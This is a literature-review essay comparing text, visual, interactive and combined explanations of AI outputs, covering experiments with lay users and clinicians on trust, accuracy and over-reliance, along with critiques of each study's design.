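The same information can be easier to access in one format than in another. In *Visual or Textual*, Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends videos and articles to students. Its visual explanation used coloured bands, a word cloud and bar charts to show how closely an item matched topics the student had not understood. The written explanation presented the same similarity scores in template sentences. All 54 participants tried both.

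Participants rated their trust at 5.64 out of 7 with visuals and 5.28 with text, and their satisfaction at 4.21 and 4.01 out of 5. Their ratings of control and transparency hardly differed. Yet 46 of the 54 said they preferred the visuals. One reason they gave was that the visuals needed no clicking, whereas the text version showed its scores only after they clicked a button. A text version that showed the scores immediately might have done better.

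Ain and colleagues say that the visuals led to more "appropriate trust", meaning trust in good recommendations and not in bad ones. They measured trust only with a questionnaire, so the higher ratings could equally mean that people would accept more bad recommendations.

Other experiments measured performance, and text tended to do well in them. In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) asked 375 people to judge the credibility of claims that fact-checking websites had already assessed. Five groups had help from an AI system that explained its verdict in text, audio, graphics, graphics with text, or graphics with audio, and a sixth group had no help. The explanations included the system's verdict, its confidence and the number of articles for and against the claim.

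People were more accurate with text or audio than with graphics alone, and adding text or audio to the graphics also improved accuracy. The audio result suggests that the words themselves helped, whether people read or heard them. But the researchers had set the system's verdicts to match the true credibility of each claim, so anyone who copied the system would have scored well. Text may have helped people understand the evidence, or it may just have made the verdict easier to notice. The experiment can't show whether people would have rejected a wrong verdict. The comparison with the sixth group can't show that explanations helped, because that group received neither explanations nor verdicts.

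Robbemond and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Szymanski and others, in which people preferred graphical explanations but did better with written ones at identifying a news article's reading time. Ain and colleagues, citing the same work, specify that lay users did better with text. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found something similar. According to Wang and colleagues, its participants found graphs more usable and intuitive than charts of feature importance, but text sometimes gave them a better understanding when they were tested.

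### Interactive displays of a model's reasoning

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to check a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Each participant saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, find the faulty step.

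| Format | Errors detected | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The interactive graph was 12.1 points ahead of plain text, but the two differed in several ways. All three interactive formats also had a summary of the problem, a separate panel for the solution and a colour for each quantity. The interactive text and graph showed one step at a time. The interactive text had all of these features without the graph and was 7.1 points ahead of plain text, leaving 5 points for the graph. A developer with limited time might get more than half of the benefit by improving the layout of the text.

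Participants also liked the graph best. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on verbal puzzles, where the graph helped but got lower ratings. Some of their participants complained about too many branches, whereas the solutions in this study had only four to seven steps, with quantities carried from one calculation to the next. People may dislike a useful graph only when it is complicated, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

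The high error rate may also have favoured interfaces that encourage people to look for mistakes. Zhou and colleagues drew their solutions from a set of 500, of which 450 contained a planted error. The same interfaces could cause many false alarms with a model that is usually right.

### Giving people both

Designers can offer both text and pictures, and people often say they want both. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023) tested an app that helps people manage chronic pain. After a user describes a flare-up, the app recommends something like a mindfulness exercise. The visual explanation showed the themes in the user's description and how much each had contributed to the recommendation. The written explanation gave reasons, for example that negative emotions increase the perception of pain and that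 mindfulness can reduce those emotions.

All 262 participants had experienced chronic pain. They first used the app with either the visual or the written explanation, and then with both together. Among those who started with visuals, 83.7% preferred the combination, compared with 73.7% of those who started with text. People valued the text for its detail, and some saw the visual version only as a summary of what they had typed, not as an explanation. That criticism is fair, because the visual version left out why emotions matter for pain. Because the two explanations differed in content as well as format, we can't tell from the result whether people preferred text itself or the reasons it gave.

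The preference was much stronger than any difference in the separate ratings. Participants rated the combination as more useful, but not as more trustworthy, transparent, persuasive or satisfying. They also always saw it second, after practising with the app. Szymanski and colleagues didn't measure how well participants understood the recommendations, and they acknowledge that lay users can misunderstand a system without knowing it.

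On a 100-point trust scale, people who liked to think hard rated the combination about 4 points lower than the single explanation, while the others rated it about 2 points higher. Both groups still preferred the combination. In the study by Ain and colleagues, need for cognition did not significantly affect how people rated the formats, but conscientiousness did. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* found that openness and experience affected which explanations helped people in a geography-guessing game. Because a different trait mattered in almost every study, designers have little basis for choosing a format by personality, and letting users switch between formats seems safer.

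### Sentences that add reasons of their own

The largest preference for text comes from an experiment in which the written and visual explanations had completely different content. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied explanations of whether a product review was fake. One version coloured the words that had most influenced a classifier. For the other, the researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews and had a language model write explanations using the same cues, such as excessive detail or a pushy tone. In one explanation, the model wrote that the reviewer had bought the product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and also as a birthday gift for a son.

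The researchers showed 166 people both versions side by side for six reviews. Participants rated them on a scale from −2 (the coloured words were much better) to +2 (the sentences were much better). Ratings averaged 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. The ratings for understanding and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.99, and those for trust and help with the decision 0.96. Participants were therefore probably expressing one general preference in several ways, so the three averages shouldn't count as separate successes.

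That preference is easy to understand, because a contradiction between two stories is a reason to doubt a review, while a coloured "great" or "toys" doesn't tell the reader what is wrong with the review. Highlighting is also less useful here because genuine and fake reviews often use the same words. Naveed and colleagues accept this and don't claim that sentences are better than highlighting in general.

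A more serious problem is that the sentences may not explain the classifier. The prompt told the language model to judge for itself whether the review was fake and then give the kind of reasons people find natural, so its reasons could be entirely different from the classifier's. Some of the cues were also unreliable. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, then learned that this wasn't always so. An explanation that repeats readers' own assumptions will seem clear and convincing even when those assumptions are wrong. The experiment couldn't detect this because it measured opinions of the explanations, not whether they helped anyone identify fake reviews.

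In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) kept the original chart and added text to it. They showed 128 people seven explanations, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a circuit board. Each person saw all seven twice, once with only a short description of the task and once with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The added text explained what the model was for, how to read the chart and what the chart meant in that case.

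With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26 points. The gains appeared in all seven cases and were largest for people who had seen the fewest explanations of this kind. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the checks for attention and honesty, but the results for those 75 were similar.

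The study measured only people's perceptions. Nobody had to predict an output, interpret a bar or spot an error, so the results can't show that people understood more. In Hong and Roth's experiment, reading a model's self-explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy. The rise in trust is even harder to interpret, because the text for the circuit board included a result from an earlier study, in which heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result would be a good reason to trust the system whether or not someone understood the chart.

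### Paid participants and short tasks

Most of these participants were paid volunteers who took part online, not a cross-section of the public. Nyberg and colleagues let people continue only if they answered at least half of the tutorial questions correctly, and 55 people failed, ran out of time or dropped out. Nearly nine in ten of the rest had a university degree. Wang and colleagues accepted only native English speakers with at least 1,000 earlier submissions on Prolific and an approval rate of 99% or more. A format that works for this group may still be too difficult for many people, though any that confuses them will probably confuse others too.

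The stakes were also low. Wang and colleagues paid a bonus of at most $4, and only to participants who got more than 70% of their answers right. Someone whose loan or benefits depended on the output might read a long explanation far more carefully, or might be too anxious to take it in. The people with chronic pain had an interest in the subject, but they tested an app for about 25 minutes and did not rely on it for treatment. None of the experiments involved people contesting a decision about themselves.

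A single session of an hour or less can't show how people respond to a display once it is familiar. A graph that seems tiring on the first day might be easy to read after a month, and people might start to ignore colours that seemed engaging at first. Naveed and colleagues made participants spend at least two minutes on each review to make sure they engaged with it, whereas shoppers usually judge reviews quickly. Their result therefore shows what people think of an explanation after reading it, which many real shoppers would not do.

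These tasks required no special knowledge. Anyone can check the order of seven objects against written clues and so notice a mistake in an explanation. Most people couldn't find a mistake in an explanation of a chest X-ray, however clear its format.

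## Experiments with doctors and other clinicians

Clinicians should be better than the public at using explanations to catch an AI system's errors. A doctor who reads X-rays, for example, can see that a heatmap has marked the wrong lung or that a sentence describes a shadow that isn't there. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do catch such errors, mostly with medical images, and the results are less encouraging than the clinicians' own ratings of the explanations.

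### Text, heatmaps or both on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of formats. The participants were 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. People with this training know enough to disagree with an AI and are also the most likely to want its help.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20, presented in random order. For each X-ray, they saw some background on the patient and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia, and rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. One block had no explanations, one had Grad-CAM heatmaps, one had text, and one had both. Kayser and colleagues told participants that each block used a different AI, so that a bad impression of one wouldn't carry over to the next, but all four used the same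 classifier. They chose the cases so that the AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time, and doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth of participants.

A component trained on sentences from real radiology reports generated the text explanations. Its input included the finding that the classifier had already picked. Camburu, who also worked on this study, had earlier tried a similar design on pairs of sentences, with the label chosen before the explanation was written. When the classifier picks the wrong finding, the text component still generates an explanation supporting it, in the style of a radiologist.

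Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its information was clinically correct, which is a different matter from faithfulness or plausibility. An explanation can correctly describe a cloudy area at the base of a lung and still use it to support the wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gave four cases:

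| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the explanation gives the error away | Misleading: the explanation makes the error look sound |
| **Right advice** | Confusing: the explanation casts doubt on a good suggestion | Convincing: the explanation supports a good suggestion |

In a misleading case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung. The radiologists had rated the explanations highly, and participants who saw them were more inclined to agree with the AI. In a revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanations helped participants reject that diagnosis.

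Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions, but the effect of text depended on whether the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text plus a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, they were most accurate with text alone, by 6.6 points over the heatmap and 5.7 over the combination. Both results make sense if text makes people agree with the AI more. Participants agreed with it 67.3% of the time when they had text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Agreeing more would improve accuracy if the AI were right 95% of the time and reduce it if the AI were right half the time, so the overall tie applies only to an AI about as accurate as this one.

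The combination of text and heatmap did best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, as in the revealing and convincing cases. In those cases, participants given both formats were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, 7.1 points more accurate than with text and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heatmap. Elsewhere, Kayser and colleagues put the gain from the combination in these cases at 4.3 points. This gain remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, though some of the study's other effects did not. In the misleading and confusing cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination lowered it by 3.9, a drop that narrowly missed significance. A hospital that adopted the combination would therefore benefit only if its AI tended to give bad explanations whenever it gave bad advice. The AI in this study did tend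 to do so, since radiologists rated its explanations of wrong suggestions much lower, but a more fluent AI's mistakes might be harder to spot.

Afterwards, participants ranked the four versions.

| Explanation | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 seconds |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 seconds |
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 seconds |
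| Both | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 seconds |

Text had the best average rank, but slightly more people ranked the combination first. Participants also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, even though the two were equally accurate.

Heatmaps may have a poor reputation because their errors are easy to see, which is also what made them useful. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated less correct heatmaps as more helpful. A bright patch outside the lungs is obviously wrong, while a sentence in the style of a radiology report sounds competent whether it's right or not. Adding the heatmap to the text took almost no extra time, which makes it a practical safeguard. Participants spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones, so they probably weren't checking either kind in much detail.

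The study is limited because participants worked online in a single session and saw text in only one style, with whatever confidence radiologists put into their reports. More hedged text might cause less over-reliance, but this seems unsettled because later work has mostly looked at other formats. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 methods that researchers have tested on clinicians, and none of them produces free text. The review also doesn't include the experiment by Kayser and colleagues.

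### Fifty-one studies, mostly small

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI systems for medical images. They found 51, nearly half of them published in 2025. Heatmaps and other feature attributions were the most common explanations, appearing in 37 studies. Thirty-three studies had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in 31 studies, moderate in 13 and low in 8. These ratings add up to 52, so one study must have been counted twice. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, so the small samples and the high risk of bias are largely the same finding.

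The table gives the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly. "Safety" means whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong outputs.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
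| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first four rows look like a success, but I would not read them that way, and neither do the reviewers entirely. -- 

Higher trust is good only if the AI deserves it. In the row for diagnostic decisions, some of the positive studies compare a doctor working alone with a doctor who has both the AI's advice and an explanation, so any gain may come entirely from the advice.

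High ratings for understanding are doubtful too, because clinicians can misjudge what they have understood. In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) studied how ophthalmologists interpreted AI outputs. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the 27 participants saw six types of output and often overestimated how well they understood them. Hong and Roth's lay readers were similarly overconfident.

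Only six studies tested safety directly, and their results split almost evenly. In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. The format of the explanation made little difference.

### What heatmaps add to the AI's advice

Researchers can measure what an explanation adds only by comparing AI advice with and without it. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* with 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training. The surgeons decided from brain scans whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each of 25 scans, they gave their own answer, answered again after seeing the AI's prediction, and gave a final answer after seeing a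 heatmap explaining it. This was a fair test of heatmaps because Jin and colleagues had compared 16 ways of making them and picked the one that best matched the model's behaviour.

| Stage | Average accuracy | Decisions changed | Changed for the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 82.5% | | |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% | 44 of 759 | 36 |
| With the heatmap as well | 88.5% | 13 of 759 | 9 |

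The surgeons did clearly better with the AI's prediction, but the further gain from adding the heatmap could easily have been due to chance. The AI alone scored 88.0% on these scans, about the same as the surgeons with its help. If the heatmaps had shown surgeons when to distrust the AI, the two together should have done better than either alone. Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they gave no reasons and described no clinical features that a surgeon could check.

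Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless count this experiment among the 23 with a positive effect on decisions, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Elsewhere in the review they acknowledge that the heatmap itself added nothing significant.

The design may have limited the heatmap's effect, because the surgeons had already answered twice before they saw it. Many also had little interest in it. Before each heatmap, Jin and colleagues asked whether the surgeon wanted an explanation, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of scans. Surgeons said yes more often when they disagreed with the AI, which is when a good explanation would matter most.

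Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, avoided the problem of timing by showing the prediction and the heatmap together. They asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces. All the geneticists first answered without help. Then 18 geneticists saw the AI's probabilities, and the other 13 saw the probabilities, a heatmap, and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had mattered. The AI was wrong about one in three photographs.

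When the AI was right, participants without heatmaps gained a net 19 correct answers per 100 from its help and those with heatmaps gained 15, a difference that was not significant. When the AI was wrong, both groups lost about 21 correct answers per 100. The heatmaps therefore did not visibly protect against bad advice, although a study with groups this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

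The results for confidence were slightly better. With heatmaps, the geneticists' confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong. They may have sensed the AI's mistakes without being sure enough to change their answers. Ud Din and colleagues summarise this study as showing high satisfaction with the explanations, but Sümer and colleagues themselves report that participants liked the AI's predictions and were sceptical of the explanations.

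More explanation can also coincide with worse decisions. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), 28 clinicians classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, first without help and then with four versions of an AI assistant, each showing more than the last.

| What the AI showed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 73.6% |
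| A diagnosis and the probability of each class | 74.1% |
| The same, plus the tumour's location | 66.3% |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked | 66.8% |

All four versions beat working without AI, but accuracy dropped by about 7 points when the location appeared. The most detailed version also took longer to use, and clinicians found it harder to understand than the plain diagnosis. Their trust didn't differ significantly between versions.

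Everyone used the versions in the same order, so tiredness could explain some or all of the drop. Clinicians agreed with the most detailed version slightly less than with the plain diagnosis, so the data don't support Ud Din and colleagues' interpretation that detailed explanations encourage over-reliance. If anything, clinicians may have been rejecting good advice, but Rezaeian and colleagues don't separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

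Ud Din and colleagues describe a larger experiment that tested over-reliance, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 mammography decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numerical details made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor method of computing heatmaps can't explain the result. The reviewers also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

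### Opposing explanations and similar cases

Some researchers have tried to make clinicians compare possibilities instead of looking at a coloured patch. Federico Cabitza and colleagues call the usual arrangement "oracular" because the AI delivers one verdict. They propose a "judicial" arrangement, in which the clinician sees explanations for and against a diagnosis, as a judge hears both sides. This is close to Miller's proposal to offer evidence without a recommendation. According to Ud Din and colleagues, a trial with ten clinicians found that the judicial format led to better diagnostic accuracy and trust calibration than the oracular one. Ten people are too few to rely on, but the result agrees with the larger experiments in *From Evidence to Decision*, where evidence on both sides also reduced reliance on wrong outputs.

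In another trial, with 16 readers, Cabitza and colleagues replaced the heatmap with similar past cases, to add friction by making readers do the comparing themselves. Accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the format leaves more of the judgement to the doctor. Specialists gained most, and the reviewers report no sign of complacency. These two trials are the only ones in the safety row of the table with positive results.

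Ud Din and colleagues conclude from results like these that explanations based on examples look more promising than heatmaps. They give most weight to an experiment with 118 participants that compared two kinds of heatmap with counterfactual images, which are versions of a scan altered just enough to change the AI's output. The counterfactual images scored higher on trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, so the experiment is weak evidence about doctors. Ud Din and colleagues also seem to count these participants in the review's total of 861 clinicians, since 118 is the largest group they list.

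Examples can also mislead. In a study with six clinicians, explanations that compared a scan with typical cases raised confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The reviewers discuss this result under heatmaps and other attributions, although their own classification counts such comparisons as examples. Classified that way, the result makes the findings on example-based explanations look less consistent. The difference between formats may depend on what the clinician has to do. A similar case shown with a verdict gives the clinician another reason to agree, while several cases with different outcomes still require the clinician to make a judgment.

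Concept-based explanations describe an image in terms that clinicians already use, such as anatomical landmarks. Three small studies of prostate scans suggest why this might help. In two, each with ten radiologists, heatmaps did poorly, partly because they marked the wrong places. In the third, seven radiologists used an interactive explanation built on clinical concepts. They reported better understanding and trust, and scored the scans more accurately. The studies differed in design, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Jin and colleagues' complaint that heatmaps leave out clinical features.

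### How a conversational system lays out its reasons

Doctors increasingly use AI through chat assistants, which can lay out their explanations in many ways. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four layouts with 22 general practitioners. The doctors had to tell apart lung conditions that look alike, such as early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation. For each patient, they had up to 90 seconds to read the file, then saw the assistant's diagnosis and an explanation, and chose one of three answers. Each doctor assessed 40 patients, half with a reliable assistant and half with one that made more mistakes.

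The layouts were a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, and ordinary text with the key evidence highlighted. They organised the information differently without adding diagnostic evidence, so this experiment separates the effects of form and content better than most.

| Layout | Accuracy | Time | Mental effort | Trust (out of 5) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93.0 seconds | 6.87 | 4.05 | 5 |
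| Flowchart | 95.5% | 105.7 seconds | 8.35 | 3.53 | 2 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88.2 seconds | 7.34 | 3.02 | 3 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 91.7 seconds | 7.92 | 4.17 | 8 |

Four doctors had no preference. The layouts did not differ significantly in accuracy, but scores were so close to 100% that there was hardly any room for a difference. The flowchart was the slowest and most tiring layout.

The doctors trusted and preferred highlighted text, although the decision tree took less effort. They said that text was familiar from other chat assistants and kept the clinical details in context. Chu and colleagues had predicted that doctors would trust the tree most and the text least. Clinicians also favoured text in the X-ray experiment. Here the preference did no measurable harm, but the test had too few errors to reveal harm of the size that Kayser and colleagues found.

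The tree's speed advantage depended on the assistant's reliability. Doctors using the tree took 79 seconds when the assistant was reliable, the fastest of any layout, and 107 seconds when it was not. With the table, their times rose only from 85 to 91 seconds. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors checked more when they had reason to doubt the assistant. A tree leads the reader along one path to the answer, which is quick to follow but may be slow to check, whereas a table lets the reader go straight to a suspicious item. Reliability also affected trust far more than layout did, raising the average rating from 2.72 to 4.66, so the doctors were evidently judging the assistant mainly by its answers.

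### The "false hope" argument

In 2021, before most of these experiments, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to fulfil people's hopes that explanations would earn clinicians' trust, make the AI's decisions transparent or help to expose bias.

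They argue that explanations leave out things a doctor needs to know. A heatmap, for example, marks a place without showing what the AI responded to there. People tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves, so the explanation reassures them without telling them much. The explanation is also an approximation and can be wrong even when the prediction is right, which gives the doctor a second output to worry about.

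Ghassemi and her co-authors instead recommend validating the AI thoroughly by testing it on many patients, including patients from other hospitals. They compare this with the way doctors confidently prescribe medicines such as paracetamol, whose mechanism is only partly understood. They accept that explanations help developers and auditors look for faults in a model, but they warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

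The later experiments support much of this, at least for heatmaps. Heatmaps did not significantly change how well the neurosurgeons, the geneticists or the 92 radiologists dealt with the AI's errors. Jin and colleagues' study also gives some support to the idea that validation builds trust. The surgeons' average rating of their trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its test results, and was 6.6 after they had used its predictions and heatmaps on 25 scans.

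One reply is that the title refers to current approaches, and that better ones may succeed. Combining text with a heatmap helped when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, and the trials of opposing explanations and similar cases also support this reply. Ud Din and colleagues reject the assumption that every explanation improves safety, but think that the right type can. The evidence for the better types is still thin, so it justifies larger trials but not yet relying on such explanations in care.

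A broader review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies on explanations or ways of showing uncertainty, 38 of which reported benefits for interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. This is a weaker reply to Ghassemi and her co-authors than it may seem, because the count includes plain confidence scores, which they were not arguing against, and doesn't isolate what an explanation adds to the AI's advice. In 22 of the studies, the format mattered, and some styles added mental effort or caused over-reliance.

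A more basic objection is that validation measures only average performance. The AI in the neurosurgeons' experiment was right about 88% of the scans, so it was wrong about three of the 25, and a surgeon could not have learned which three from a validation report. An explanation gives the surgeon a chance of finding out, as the revealing cases in the X-ray experiment show. A probability might do this more simply, although adding probabilities made almost no difference to the accuracy of the clinicians studied by Rezaeian and colleagues.

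The comparison with medicines also sets a high standard for validation. Doctors accept drugs they don't fully understand because trials have measured what happens to patients who take them. Strong and colleagues found that studies of clinicians working with AI usually measure short-term task performance and seldom measure patient outcomes. Until more trials measure those outcomes, a hospital that relies on validation instead of explanations has weaker evidence than it would accept for a drug.

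## Surveys and interviews on what different users want

Designers need to know what people want from explanations as well as what helps them, because an explanation can't improve a doctor's decisions if the doctor never reads it. Researchers usually study these preferences with rating scales and interviews, and much of this work is with clinicians.

### Eight epilepsy specialists

Eight physicians, all specialists from two German epilepsy departments, rated the "because", counterfactual and exclusion sentences written by Liedeker and colleagues. Each physician first read short reports on ten real patients and gave a diagnosis with reasons. They then rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on whether it was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and whether they would explain the case to a colleague in a similar way. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each physician for about 45 minutes.

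The "because" sentences were rated the most comprehensible and plausible. The counterfactual and exclusion sentences were reasonably comprehensible, with median ratings above 3, but fell further behind on plausibility. Part of that gap may come from substituting features that experts considered relevant, a step the researchers describe only for the "because" sentences.

The specialists rated the counterfactual and exclusion texts as less complete than a "because" sentence with two features, which surprised the researchers because those texts cover both rejected diagnoses. One possible reason is that a physician who wants a justification for "syncope" looks for the signs of syncope, which a text about the other two diagnoses may not mention.

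Most of the specialists gave all three kinds of explanation low scores for use with a colleague, although their own explanations followed similar patterns. They most often wrote that the patient was a typical case of the diagnosis, and next most often that other diagnoses didn't fit. In the interviews they gave two main reasons for the low scores. Nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was, and the system produced the same kinds of sentence for every patient, whether the case was easy or hard. The first reason concerns missing information about the AI, so the low scores don't reflect only the three formats.

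They disagreed about what to add. Some wanted graphics or statistics on similar patients, and others worried about overload.

The study collected up to 240 sets of ratings, but they came from only eight people, all from departments where some of the researchers worked, so they can't support much generalisation. Even if eight randomly chosen specialists all agreed on something, the share of all specialists who agree could be as low as 63% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Liedeker and colleagues regard the answers as representative because the participants were so experienced, but experience makes doctors' medical judgement more reliable without making their preferences typical. The participants also hardly needed help, since their average confidence in their own diagnoses was 4.13 out of 5. An emergency doctor who sees few seizures might want something quite different. The study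 does establish that a doctor can find an explanation plausible and still not want to use it, since a few clear cases are enough to show this.

### When two explanations of one alert disagree

Different attribution methods often identify different causes for the same output. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they would do about such disagreements. The interviews used a prototype that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's condition would trigger the hospital's early-warning score. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw two methods' lists of the three most important factors. For the first patient, one list began with the vital sign that triggered the alarm, while the other omitted it. For the second, both lists included the sign but ranked it differently.

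The disagreement didn't trouble the participants much. Twelve of the 14 said explanations prompt a review of the patient and that staff weigh them along with everything else they know. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". A senior doctor pointed out that in medicine, different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. But three participants worried that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

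This attitude makes sense if the alert is meant to send someone to the bedside, because both lists lead to the same action. But Rahman and colleagues chose only correct alerts. With a false alarm, a plausible list could send the team looking for a problem that isn't there, and a second list that contradicted it might be a useful warning. The interviews can't show whether clinicians would heed that warning. One doctor said a list made more sense because it fitted "my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness.

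The participants also described the display they would like:

| Request | Raised by (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Trends in vital signs, not routine facts such as length of stay | 10 |
| The patient's history and other conditions | 9 |
| Short, simple explanations that staff can choose to open | 7 |
| How certain the prediction is, and how it might be biased | 6 |
| Clear graphics with little text | 5 |
| Colour coding for the level of deterioration | 3 |

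These figures show how many participants mentioned a topic, and those who didn't mention it didn't necessarily disagree. The requests for more context conflict with the requests for brevity, and Rahman and colleagues suggest a short summary with details on demand.

Clinicians may rarely ask for those details. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician would open the explanation if the AI's risk rating differed from their own, but probably not if the two matched. Jin and colleagues saw the same behavior in neurosurgeons who were offered heatmaps. This saves time, but nobody checks the explanation when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

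Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool. This is the participants' prediction, as the researchers didn't follow anyone over time. Eleven participants had used decision-support tools, but none of those tools was driven by AI.

### Favourite formats among clinicians

Clinicians who can compare several formats often choose a combination. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about written, visual and mixed explanations. The physicians gave a written report combined with a box around the suspicious area the highest ratings for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability.

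In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh compared explanations of a model that assesses risk in pregnancy. Eleven preferred if-then rules combined with SHAP values in each of the first two cases, and eight did in a third, more complex case. A difference of three people is too small to show that combinations appeal less in complex cases. All 14 had less than five years of clinical experience, so the result may not hold for senior staff.

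Some users prefer a simpler explanation to a fuller one. In a thesis by Orlowska, clinicians found that SHAP was the most comprehensible and helpful of three tools and took the least effort. Araucana, which fits a small decision tree around one patient, took more effort, and a Bayesian network took too much effort to be useful. Infectious-disease clinicians preferred SHAP, while emergency clinicians liked both SHAP and Araucana, so a hospital that surveyed only one department could easily choose a format the other wouldn't have picked.

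### Guidance for clinicians, technical detail for AI experts

People who build AI systems don't necessarily share users' idea of a good explanation. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines, while the AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. In the systems themselves, the clinicians valued new insights that fit the situation, and the AI experts valued good performance figures.

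For the toy seizure model, an AI expert might report its accuracy on a test set. A doctor would find it more useful to know that the model outputs "seizure" for every patient with a bitten tongue, because the doctor could then look again at a patient who hit their chin in a fall. This is also a technical fact about the model, so the two groups can want some of the same information. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes an earlier interview study in which pathologists wanted to know how conservative or liberal an AI tool's decisions were and what kind of data it had learned from. Both are global facts about a model that help a pathologist decide how far to rely on it.

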